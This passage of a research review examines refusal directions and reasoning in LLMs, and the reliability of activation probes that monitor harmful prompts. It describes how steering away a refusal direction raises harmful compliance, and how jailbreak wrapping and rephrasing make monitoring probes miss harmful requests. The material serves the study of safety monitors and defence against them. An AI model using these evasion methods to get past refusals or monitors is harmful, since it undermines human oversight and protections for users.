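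They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and five answers for each chain, then scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the model decided before it began to reason, answers to the same prompt would vary equally whether or not they shared a chain. In all four models, fixing the chain reduced the variation substantially. In GPT-OSS-20B the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the chain almost completely determined the outcome.

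To find which sentence determined whether the model complied, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut reasoning chains off after each sentence and had the model finish them ten times. They used 32 prompts per model on which different chains led to different outcomes. In the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 when the chain opened with the model itself trying to figure out how someone might do it, and 0.00 when it opened with someone asking the model how to do it. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined gradually over the whole chain. These patterns may not hold for requests that a model always refuses, because the 32 prompts were ones where the chain mattered most.

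Ablating a refusal direction raised harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also reduced scores on reasoning benchmarks, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value.

*Beyond a Single Direction* helps explain why steering is less reliable. The study used a direction from either the end of the prompt or the end of the reasoning to steer DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B towards complying with 100 harmful requests it had always refused. The table gives the compliance rate at the best layer for each set-up.

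| Source of the direction | Reasoning | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| no steering | original | 0 |
| end of the prompt | original | 39 |
| end of the reasoning | original | 43 |
| end of the prompt | removed | 70 |
| end of the prompt | rewritten under steering | 94 |
| no steering | rewritten earlier under steering | 48 |

If the original reasoning stays in place, the model still attends to its objections as it writes the answer. Steering changes the activations at one layer, but later layers can rebuild the refusal signal from the text of those objections. A direction found at the end of the reasoning did only slightly better than one found at the end of the prompt, so the mismatch between the two positions can't be the main problem. Steering works well when the model can rewrite its reasoning, because the new text then contains reasons to comply.

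In the last row, this text produced 48% compliance without steering, so it has an effect of its own. The 70% figure is harder to interpret because there was no unsteered run with the reasoning removed, and deleting the reasoning may have weakened refusal by itself. All the figures come from a single model.

Itai and colleagues' results are consistent with this account. They found that steering Qwen3-4B had nearly the same effects across layers with its reasoning mode on and off (correlations of 0.94 for requests the model should decline and 0.93 for those it should answer). The model always wrote its reasoning under steering, so there were no earlier objections to counteract the steering.

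### Different encodings or different routes

Successful ablation is better evidence of a shared encoding than successful addition, because removing a direction stops refusal only if refusal depended on that direction. By this standard, the languages share one encoding of refusal. Yoruba is weaker at an earlier step, because harmful requests activate the direction less strongly.

Refusals of impossible, unclear or unanswerable requests are best understood as partly the same behaviour as safety refusals, with different triggers. The model encodes the reason for declining separately, which is why the wording of a steered refusal depends on which direction is used. But probes trained on safety refusals also work on refusals due to missing knowledge, and subtracting a safety direction can make a model answer questions it should decline. A probe for one trigger still may not detect another.

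Instructed refusal is the kind most likely to be encoded differently from safety refusal, because models still mostly refuse when instructed to after safety directions are removed. The evidence is incomplete until someone finds a direction whose removal stops instructed refusal and leaves the answers coherent.

A model can also arrive at a refusal through its written reasoning. Refitting the direction at a later token brought little improvement, so a difference in how refusal is encoded is not the main obstacle. The intervention has to act while the model is writing its reasoning. Monitoring has to cover the reasoning too, because a probe that scores only the prompt can miss a decision the model reaches several sentences later.

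## Do probes for harmful prompts detect harm or wording?

A probe may not detect harm in unfamiliar text, even if a refusal direction can steer the model in many languages. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for harmful prompts mostly learn surface patterns, such as the form of a sentence or the presence of alarming words. Their probes failed badly on new datasets, and wording explains much of the failure. Other researchers have trained probes that transfer well, so how well a probe transfers depends heavily on its training data.

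### How a detector is built and why it looked reliable

Wang and colleagues trained each detector on the last token's activation at the last layer, as earlier studies had done. Each detector was a support vector machine, which fits the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. For each test they paired one harmful dataset with one harmless dataset, took at most 500 prompts from each, and held out 20% for testing. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families and had 4 to 72 billion parameters.

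Accuracy on the held-out prompts exceeded 98% in every combination. Earlier studies had reported similar accuracy and included plots in which harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters. Because the test prompts were new and the classifier was simple, it seemed reasonable to conclude that the probe had detected a clear harm signal in the activations.

However, the test prompts came from the same two datasets as the training prompts. Any consistent difference between the datasets, such as length or typical opening words, is then as useful to the classifier as harm itself. To see how much surface text could achieve, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only word counts and no language model. Such a classifier computes

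$$s = b + \sum_w n_w \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{harmful})}{P(w \mid \text{harmless})}$$

where $n_w$ is the number of times the word or short phrase $w$ occurs in the prompt. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and most exceeded 95%. Probes on the model's first layer, where little processing has taken place, reached 94% to 98%.

A probe and a classifier that uses only the words of a prompt can both pass an easy test for different reasons, so similar scores don't prove that the probe relied on words. In experiments by Li and colleagues, activation probes beat a words-only baseline by at least 10 percentage points in most cases. Activations can therefore carry information beyond vocabulary, but accuracy on familiar data can't show whether a probe uses it.

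### Transfer to HarmBench and AdvBench

Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca and a harmful dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on datasets not used in training. Dolly is a collection of harmless instructions and questions. The table shows percent accuracy for three of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
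|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

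Probes did no better on larger models than on smaller ones, and no better on chat models than on their base versions. They detected 33% to 47% of AdvBench prompts on three base models and 34% to 43% on the chat models.

Each of the new datasets contains only one class, so accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench is recall, and accuracy on Dolly is 100% minus the false-positive rate. The threshold came from the training data, so a baseline shift could explain the low recall.

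The published figures put limits on how well the ranking survived. Suppose that a probe flags a share $t$ of harmful prompts and a share $f$ of harmless ones. Draw one prompt of each kind at random. With probability $t(1-f)$ the probe flags only the harmful one, so it has ranked the pair correctly. With probability $f(1-t)$ it flags only the harmless one, so it has ranked the pair wrongly. The remaining pairs could go either way, which gives

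$$t(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-t)$$

For the Llama 3.1 70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions, $t$ is 0.005 on HarmBench and $f$ is 0.054 on Dolly. Given these values, the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.946, so we can infer almost nothing about the quality of the ranking from the accuracy figures.

These results are more informative about what a new threshold could achieve. The same probe flagged 5.4% of Dolly. Cutting that to 1% would require a higher threshold, which can only reduce recall, so recall on HarmBench at 1% false positives on Dolly is at most 0.5%. The same argument applies to all 14 combinations of model and training set, because every probe flagged at least 4.8% of Dolly. Changing the threshold would not have made any of them a good detector at a low false-positive rate on this mixture of data.

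The Llama 70B probe flagged harmless Dolly prompts about ten times as often as harmful HarmBench prompts. The form of the prompts explains this better than a loss of the harm signal, which would have made the two rates about equal. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of commands, so a probe trained on the two can learn to treat questions as harmful. Such a probe would not flag the commands that make up most of HarmBench and AdvBench, but it would flag some of the many ordinary questions in Dolly, such as one about the difference between hardwood and softwood. BeaverTailsEval also consists largely of questions, so the probe could have used the same shortcut there.

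### Harmless prompts in a harmful form

Wang and colleagues tested for surface patterns directly by having GPT-4o "clean" harmful prompts, replacing the dangerous content but keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on an original harmful dataset and a harmless one, then tested them on the cleaned prompts. They also had GPT-4o reword the cleaned prompts and change their sentence structure. The table gives accuracy in percent for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless data.

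| Model | Harmful dataset | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

Cleaned prompts are harmless, so accuracy on them is the share that the probe classifies as harmless. An accuracy of 24.4% means that the probe flagged 75.6% of them as harmful. Across all the datasets tested, this false-alarm rate was 63% to 92%. One passage in the paper predicts that a probe that detected harm would have lower accuracy on cleaned prompts, which would be true only if those prompts were still labelled harmful. But with those labels, the last column would mean that probes flagged nearly all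 the harmless paraphrases. The rest of the paper treats the errors as false alarms, which is the more plausible reading.

The false alarms are strong evidence that the probes responded to something other than harm. They don't show that the activations lacked a harm signal, or even that the probes didn't use it, since the original harmful prompts might still have scored higher than their cleaned versions. Every training prompt with AdvBench's phrasing was harmful, so the probes had no examples from which to learn that harmless prompts could use it too. The harmless blunt prompt in the toy model caused a false alarm in the same way.

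Some cleaned prompts may also have retained traces of the originals. GPT-4o was instructed to use similar-sounding replacements, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" given as an example. Final punctuation is less likely to explain why the probes flagged cleaned prompts. Llorente-Saguer found that HarmBench prompts lack the full stop that ends AdvBench prompts, yet the probes flagged cleaned prompts from both at similar rates.

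The recovery after paraphrasing confirms that phrasing affects the score. But Wang and colleagues paraphrased only cleaned prompts, which are all harmless, so a probe that classified any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would also have done well. The transfer tests suggest that this may have happened, since probes often classified harmful prompts from new datasets as harmless. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would show whether the probes could still detect harm without the familiar phrasing.

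The probes were also sensitive to particular words. They raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process. Changing the type of classifier did not help with the cleaned prompts. On Gemma 3 4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also reached 99% on familiar data but only about 23% to 30% on cleaned prompts.

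### Changing the words and asking the model

Other tests of vocabulary have given conflicting results. Li and colleagues replaced words with synonyms in the 820 of 4,000 prompts that had a suitable rewrite, and AUROC fell by only 0.7 points. Their probes evidently did not depend on a few exact words, but synonyms preserve the topic and sentence structure, so the test can't rule out the patterns that Wang and colleagues identified. In another of Li and colleagues' scenarios, a classifier based on length alone reached an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama, which shows that a surface feature other than vocabulary can predict the label.

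*The Illusion of Intent* reports a much larger effect from removing the most predictive words, with probe AUROC falling from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several models. The paper treats this as evidence that the probes relied on surface features. The probes clearly depended on those words, but an AUROC below 0.10 is far from the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC above 0.90, so the two classes of prompts still differed systematically after the edit. The edit may have introduced a new difference between the classes, and deleting the words that express a harmful request can also remove the harm.

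As a simpler check, Wang and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether each prompt was harmful. The models classified 99.8% to 100% of Alpaca and Dolly prompts correctly, and 96.5% to 99.8% of HarmBench and AdvBench prompts. The probes' failures on HarmBench and AdvBench therefore can't be due to the models not understanding the requests.

Two explanations remain. The activations the probes used may have contained a harm signal that training on the wrong contrast failed to isolate. Or the model may have formed a clear judgement only because it was asked for one. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, since David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, improved probes' performance on new datasets by adding a classification instruction after the prompt.

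Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along their directions of greatest variation. Original and cleaned prompts overlapped, while other datasets formed separate clusters. These plots are weak evidence that harm is missing from the activations, because a signal can be reliable while accounting for little of the overall variation. Llorente-Saguer's harm directions, for example, were about 82 degrees from the direction along which harmless prompts varied most.

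### A probe trained on harder examples

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had reported a nearly opposite result. They trained linear probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent, and the probes reached an AUROC of 0.999 on data unlike their training set. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, this would correspond to about 98% recall at a 1% false positive rate.

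The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The team noticed that only Alpaca contained questions, so questions were linked to harmless prompts, whereas in ForbiddenQuestions they were linked to harmful ones. They removed this and other formatting differences, such as closing brackets, before training the final probes.

They also added difficult examples of both classes. Some harmful requests came with jailbreak text, including role-play and an adversarial suffix. Some harmless examples contained the full text of a harmful request inside an innocent task, such as counting its words. A probe could not classify all these examples correctly by looking for dangerous words, because the same words appeared under both labels. In the formula for shortcuts, this overlap brings the shares $p_1$ and $p_0$ closer together and removes much of the vocabulary from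 the direction.

The test data included AdvBench, an internal chat dataset and prompts that models often refuse by mistake. They also included two jailbreaks and two innocent tasks that were absent from training. The tasks were to repeat the text in capitals and to list synonyms for its key words. These tests are hard for a word-based detector, but they are still variations on the kind of examples in the training set. An AUROC of 0.999 on them doesn't guarantee the same performance on other inputs, such as long emails or tables.

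The main purpose of the experiment was to test sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and people can interpret many of these features. Smith and colleagues expected that a probe restricted to a few features would pick up the essential concepts and ignore accidental patterns. They found the opposite:

- Probes that used a single feature could not fit even the training data well.
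- Probes with about 20 features fitted the training data but transferred worse than ordinary linear probes.
- Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.
- Linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also transferred worse, so the reconstruction had lost useful information.

The features did help the team find faults in the data. The team noticed the link between questions and Alpaca because one of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks. Correcting this fault also helped the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have learned the shortcut.

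In a comment on the post, Sam Marks disputed what the comparison showed about sparse autoencoders. Marks argued that even a perfect set of features might not help, because the experiment mainly tests whether classifiers that use few concepts transfer better, and that a fairer test would let people exclude features they recognised as irrelevant. Neel Nanda, one of the post's authors, replied that the large gap still counted against the autoencoders, because either they had failed to find harmful intent or the model has no single concept of it. If the model has no such concept, a successful linear probe may combine many features related to harm, and its performance on a new kind of input will depend on which of those features are present.

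### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured transfer across a much broader collection of 18 datasets. Of its roughly 105,000 prompts, 47% were harmful or attacks on the model. The prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, instructions hidden in other text, ordinary requests and emails. Fomin merged two similar datasets, then trained a logistic regression probe on 16 of the resulting 17 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The table compares the AUROC from this leave-one-dataset-out test with the AUROC from ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing.

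| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The gap of 8.0 to 16.5 points is serious, but much smaller than the drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues report. Training on 16 datasets gives a probe more varied examples of harm than training on one, and AUROC, unlike accuracy, does not depend on a fixed threshold.

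Recall varied widely between the datasets behind the overall figure. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama 3.1 8B probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench prompts but only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts, even though both datasets contain harmful requests and the probe tested on each was trained on data that included the other. When Fomin removed both from training, combined accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so part of the success on AdvBench came from training on a similar dataset. Recall also depended on token position, rising to 97.7% on AdvBench and 65.0% on HarmBench at the final prompt token.

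False alarm rates varied just as much between datasets. The probe flagged 0.4% of Dolly but 17.4% of a collection of company emails. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another, so no single threshold worked well for all of them.

These shifts also affect the AUROC in the table. Fomin pooled the scores from all rounds, but a different probe scored each dataset. If one probe gives consistently lower scores than another, the harmful prompts it scores can rank below harmless prompts scored by the other, even if each probe ranks prompts correctly within its own dataset. The gap of 8 to 16 points may therefore reflect baseline shifts as well as worse ranking within datasets.

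On some datasets, the Llama probe was clearly worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.994 to 0.655 among the datasets with both classes, and changing the threshold can't fix the poor ranking at the low end. Luo and colleagues found a similar loss when they applied their attention-based classifier to WildJailbreak in four other models, where its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.85.

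At a 3% false-positive rate for both, Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests and Fomin's probe caught 63.9%. The probe did better on jailbreaks, catching 55.6% to Llama Guard 3's 28.9%. A probe that transfers imperfectly may therefore still catch jailbreaks that a dedicated text classifier misses.

### Are dataset shortcuts responsible?

The gap plausibly arises because probes learn to recognise datasets. Six of Fomin's datasets contained only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones, so the source dataset often determined the label. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from raw activations with 89.1% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

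Fomin looked for shortcuts among the features of a sparse autoencoder. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after leaving out dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means that the feature's weight is stable whichever dataset is left out, while a low or negative value means that its importance depends on a particular dataset. Fomin counted features with values below 0.5 as shortcuts and found 14 among the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama 3.1 8B and 22 among the top 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The share of Llama's top 50 counted as shortcuts ranges from 14% to 56% for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7.

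Removing the 14 Llama features changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features take their place. The test shows that deleting a few suspicious features doesn't close the gap, but it can't rule out shortcuts in general as the cause, because the autoencoder has 131,072 features and information about the source may be spread over many of them.

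A second experiment removed the 16 directions that best identified the source dataset. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 points overall, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify harm, so it is difficult to remove one without damaging the other. Other standard remedies, including reweighting the data and training the probe to ignore which dataset a prompt came from, changed accuracy by at most 1 point.

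### Why results on the same benchmark differ

Studies of HarmBench show how both sides of the dispute can have sound measurements. Each probe in the table was trained without HarmBench.

| Study and model | Training data | Result on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca | 7.5% caught |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca | 29.0% caught |
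| Fomin, Llama 3.1 8B | 16 other datasets | 42.8% caught |
| David and Fomin, Llama 3.1 8B | 12 other datasets | AUROC 0.809; 24.2% caught at 1% false positives |
| Llorente-Saguer, average of 12 small models | AdvBench and Alpaca | AUROC 0.961 against Alpaca |

The best result comes from the study whose training and test data were most alike. Llorente-Saguer's training prompts were mostly commands in both classes, so the probe had little chance to learn to associate questions with harm, and the harmless test prompts resembled those in training. Llorente-Saguer also used only HarmBench's 200 standard requests, while Fomin's 400 included requests with additional context. David and Fomin compared HarmBench with a broader mixture of harmless prompts.

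Part of the disagreement also comes from the choice of measure. On AdvBench, David and Fomin's probe for Gemma 4 12B had an AUROC of 0.980 but detected only 21.0% of the harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. With the same AUROC, it would have detected about 72% if the scores for harmful and harmless prompts had followed normal distributions with equal variance. A small group of harmless prompts with very high scores can cause this shortfall, because it raises the threshold needed to keep false positives at 1% but barely changes the AUROC.

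Matched pairs test more directly whether probes detect harm or wording. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad contrast between harmful and harmless requests, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 matched pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests in those pairs. Choosing new thresholds on matched training pairs still left an error of 0.23 to 0.33, so a baseline shift was only part of the problem.

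Within each pair, the probes gave the harmful request the higher score 83% to 93% of the time, so they had learned something about harm beyond what the two requests had in common. But scores often differed more between pairs than within them. A harmless request on one subject could therefore score higher than a harmful request on another, and a monitor that scores one request at a time has no counterpart to compare it with.

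## Why do probes miss disguised requests?

A disguised request surrounds harmful content with other text, such as a story or a role for the model to play. Probes trained on plain prompts often miss these requests, even when they catch nearly all of the same requests in plain form. This is partly because the surrounding text changes the activation at the single token the probe usually reads, and partly because the probe was trained only to separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones.

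### The same requests, plain and wrapped

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes that read the activation at the final prompt token of three chat models. The probes' design comes from SafeSwitch, a safety system that runs a component to make the model refuse only if the probe flags the prompt, so a miss leaves the model without that protection. The training prompts were plain harmful and harmless requests.

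Doda's main test used harmful requests from the SorryBench collection that were not in the training data. The probes scored each request in plain form and again inside jailbreak text from HarmBench, which gave 900 wrapped prompts. The table shows the percentage flagged, with the harmless XSTest prompts for comparison.

| Prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo-3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SorryBench, plain | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
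| SorryBench, wrapped | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| XSTest (harmless) | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |

The underlying requests are the same, so the wrapping must cause the drop. Unfamiliar data can't explain it, because the probes also flagged 99.2% to 99.8% of AdvBench and 96.2% to 100% of HarmBench's direct requests.

A lower threshold would catch more wrapped requests but would also flag more of XSTest, where the false-positive rate is already 23% to 36%. By the same bounds used earlier for HarmBench and Dolly, the AUROC for wrapped requests against XSTest is at most 0.94 in Llama, 0.96 in Mistral and 0.87 in OLMo-3. At 1% false positives on XSTest, recall can't exceed the figures in the middle row.

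This rules out a single better threshold for all inputs. Wrapping may still have shifted the baseline, which a separate threshold for wrapped prompts would correct. Doda wrapped only harmful requests, so the results can't show whether the baseline shifted.

The effect of added text also depends on the model. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) appended one fixed string to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The share flagged by a middle-layer probe fell from 89% to 22% in Vicuna 7B, but only from 94% to 93% in Llama 2 7B. The Vicuna probe caught none of 300 prompts that an attacker had optimised to evade it.

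### Reading earlier tokens

To test whether the probes had recognised the harmful request earlier in the prompt, Doda applied the same probes at every token of the prompts they had missed. The original request appeared word for word in 279 of the 696 missed prompts. In all 279, the score exceeded the threshold somewhere within the request but not at the final token. The average peak within the request was 0.95 to 1.00, depending on the model, and the average final score was 0.12 to 0.17. For plain harmful prompts, the average final score was 0.89 or higher.

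Doda concludes that the probe can detect evidence of harm at earlier tokens but no longer at the final one. However, harmless prompts also score high at earlier tokens. Flagging a prompt whenever any token exceeded the threshold caught every wrapped request, but it also flagged every XSTest prompt. In Llama, the peak score averaged 0.998 both on XSTest and on the harmful requests the probe had missed. The probes were trained only on final tokens, so activations at earlier tokens were also out of distribution, and a high score there may reflect an alarming word.

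A better test uses a classifier trained on whole prompts. Doda reduced each token's activation to 64 dimensions and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states (two, in this case), each with its own typical activations. For a prompt with reduced activations $z_1, \dots, z_T$, the score is

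$$s = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{P_{\text{harmful}}(z_1, \dots, z_T)}{P_{\text{harmless}}(z_1, \dots, z_T)}$$

A high score means that the model of harmful prompts fits the sequence better. Doda trained the models and set the threshold using only the plain prompts used for the final-token probes.

| Result (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo-3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapped requests flagged | 98.1 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
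| Final-token misses recovered | 94.4 | 89.8 | 94.5 |
| XSTest flagged | 9.5 | 15.0 | 6.0 |

Detection rose and false alarms fell, so a lower threshold alone can't explain the improvement. It also came without any disguised training examples. But there were still no harmless requests in the same wrapping, so the new classifier may be flagging the wrapping itself. Length is one possible cue. Doda found weak to moderate correlations between length and score within each group of prompts (−0.03 to 0.48), but differences in length between groups could still affect the scores. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a detector ready for use.

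### Wider probes and other layers

The final-token probes compress each activation to 64 numbers before classifying it, which might discard the signal. Doda tested this by widening the step to 1,024 numbers. Detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama, barely changed in Mistral and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo-3, so the compression is not the main reason the probes miss these requests.

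Doda also measured how much of the difference between missed wrapped requests and harmless training prompts lies in the 64-dimensional space that the probe uses. That space contained 2.4% to 3.5% of the difference's squared length, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% for the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have about 1.6% of its squared length there, so the probe detects very little of what sets the missed requests apart. But much of that difference may come from the wrapping, which a harm detector should ignore.

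The choice of layer can matter more than the width. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared probes at an early and a middle layer of Vicuna on two tasks: separating harmful from harmless JailbreakBench prompts, and separating two harmless collections from each other.

| Probe | AUROC, harmful against harmless | AUROC, two harmless collections |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.643 | 0.866 |
| Middle layer | 0.933 | 0.792 |

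The early-layer probe mostly separated prompts by topic. The middle-layer probe detected harm in plain requests, but its scores also depended on where a prompt came from, which would explain why its threshold didn't transfer to other sets of prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold to flag about 1% of a collection of general instructions, but the middle-layer probe then flagged 26% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts and 15% of a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

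### Attack methods left out of training

Adding disguised prompts to the training data should help with similar disguises but may not help with new ones. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) studied this on five models, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts built from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods.

Kirch and colleagues compared a linear probe with two non-linear ones, a small neural network (MLP) and a small transformer. All three used activations from the final prompt token, averaged over the layers. The probes predicted whether an attack would succeed, not whether a request was harmful. Every request in the set was harmful, and an automated grader judged whether the model had complied.

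Kirch and colleagues first tested probes on the same attack methods used in training. Accuracy exceeded 80% in three models and was at least 70% in the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. They then retrained the probes, leaving out one of the most successful methods each time. Average accuracy on the omitted methods was between 41% and 64% in four of the models, depending on the type of probe, and between 74% and 79% in Ministral 8B. Averaged over the five models, the three types of probe were within about 3 percentage points of one another, so non-linear probes did not solve the transfer problem.

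The accuracy figures may partly reflect a misplaced threshold. The training data for the main test contained equal numbers of successes and failures, but most attacks fail. Against Llama 3.2 3B, the most effective method succeeded only 14% of the time. If the test sets kept these natural rates, always predicting failure would be right at least 86% of the time on that model, while the probes averaged 55% to 64%. In that case, the probes must have predicted success far too often. The new wrapping could cause this by shifting the probes' baseline scores, and the AUROC for each omitted method would show whether the probes still ranked successful attacks above failed ones.

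The non-linear MLP steered the models much more strongly than the linear probe. Without steering, the models complied with an average of 21% of 100 plain harmful requests. Steering with the MLP raised this to 41% or lowered it to 5%, depending on the direction of the change, while the linear probe only raised it to 28% or lowered it to 15%. Kirch and colleagues conclude that the features behind successful jailbreaks are non-linear. But their linear steering used the weights of a logistic regression. In Karlekar and colleagues' refusal tests on Gemma, such weights steered much less strongly than a difference in means, so a better-chosen direction might have narrowed the gap.

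### Detectors that model the disguise

Some detectors look for the disguise as well as the harm. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, compute two directions from the last token's activation. The "toxic" direction $v_t$ comes from the differences between harmful and harmless prompts, and the "jailbreak" direction $v_j$ from the differences between disguised and plain harmful prompts. For a new prompt with activation $x$, the scores are

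$$s_t = \cos(x - \mu_{\text{harmless}},\ v_t), \qquad s_j = \cos(x - \mu_{\text{harmful}},\ v_j)$$

where each $\mu$ is an average activation. The two scores use different layers, chosen to separate the relevant groups. JBShield flags a prompt as a jailbreak only if both scores exceed their thresholds. In principle, this avoids flagging a harmless story, which should have a low toxic score.

JBShield averaged 95% accuracy across nine attack methods and five models with about 30 calibration prompts of each kind. The calibration prompts were sampled at random from the same dataset as the test prompts, so the figure measures detection of known methods. In Mistral 7B, increasing the number of calibration prompts from 10 to 50 raised accuracy on one method from 55% to 79% but lowered it on another from 87% to 78%.

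Zhang and colleagues argue that models still recognise harm in disguised requests. As evidence, they computed a toxic direction for each attack method and looked up the words closest to it. At one layer of Mistral 7B, the words for plain harmful prompts included "caution" and "warning". "Caution" also appeared for four of the nine attack methods, but the words for other methods included "understood", "translate" and "decode", which describe the disguise or the reply. The formula for shortcuts predicts this result when every disguised prompt is harmful and every harmless prompt is plain.

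FrameShield uses better-matched data to try to separate the two. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) distinguish a request's goal (what it asks for) from its framing (how it presents the goal). They had GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts to change one and keep the other, producing GoalFrameBench, a set of 6,269 prompts. It includes harmless goals in elaborate framings, the control that Doda's tests lacked.

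A small network then learns to turn each activation into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training brings the goal vectors closer together when two prompts share a goal, and does the same for framing. It also discourages overlap between the vectors and requires them to preserve enough information to reconstruct the activation. FrameShield uses only the framing vector. It learns how framing varies across about 1,200 harmless prompts, and flags prompts that deviate from this pattern by more than a threshold meant to pass 95% of harmless ones.

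The method depends on the framing vector retaining some information about the goal. Otherwise, a harmful and a harmless request in the same framing would get the same score. In Llama 3 8B, the goal explained 18% of the variation in the framing vector, almost as much as the 22% explained by framing. Farzam and colleagues deliberately accept some overlap between framing and goal because removing it could discard signals useful for detection.

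Another test of FrameShield used categories of goal, such as fraud or misinformation, that were missing from its reference set of harmless prompts. The table shows accuracy in percent for two versions, one using the last layer and one using a layer chosen on calibration prompts. JBShield's results are for the original test.

| Model | JBShield | Last layer, known goals | Last layer, new goals | Chosen layer, known goals | Chosen layer, new goals |
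|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75 | 82 | 72 | 76 | 83 |
| Llama 2 7B | 73 | 58 | 69 | 80 | 72 |
| Vicuna 7B | 60 | 67 | 72 | 81 | 73 |
| Vicuna 13B | 63 | 76 | 79 | 81 | 59 |
| Mistral 7B | 71 | 79 | 67 | 76 | 83 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 59 | 66 | 74 | 74 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66 | 79 | 72 | 94 | 65 |
| Qwen3 4B | 70 | 76 | 73 | 89 | 75 |

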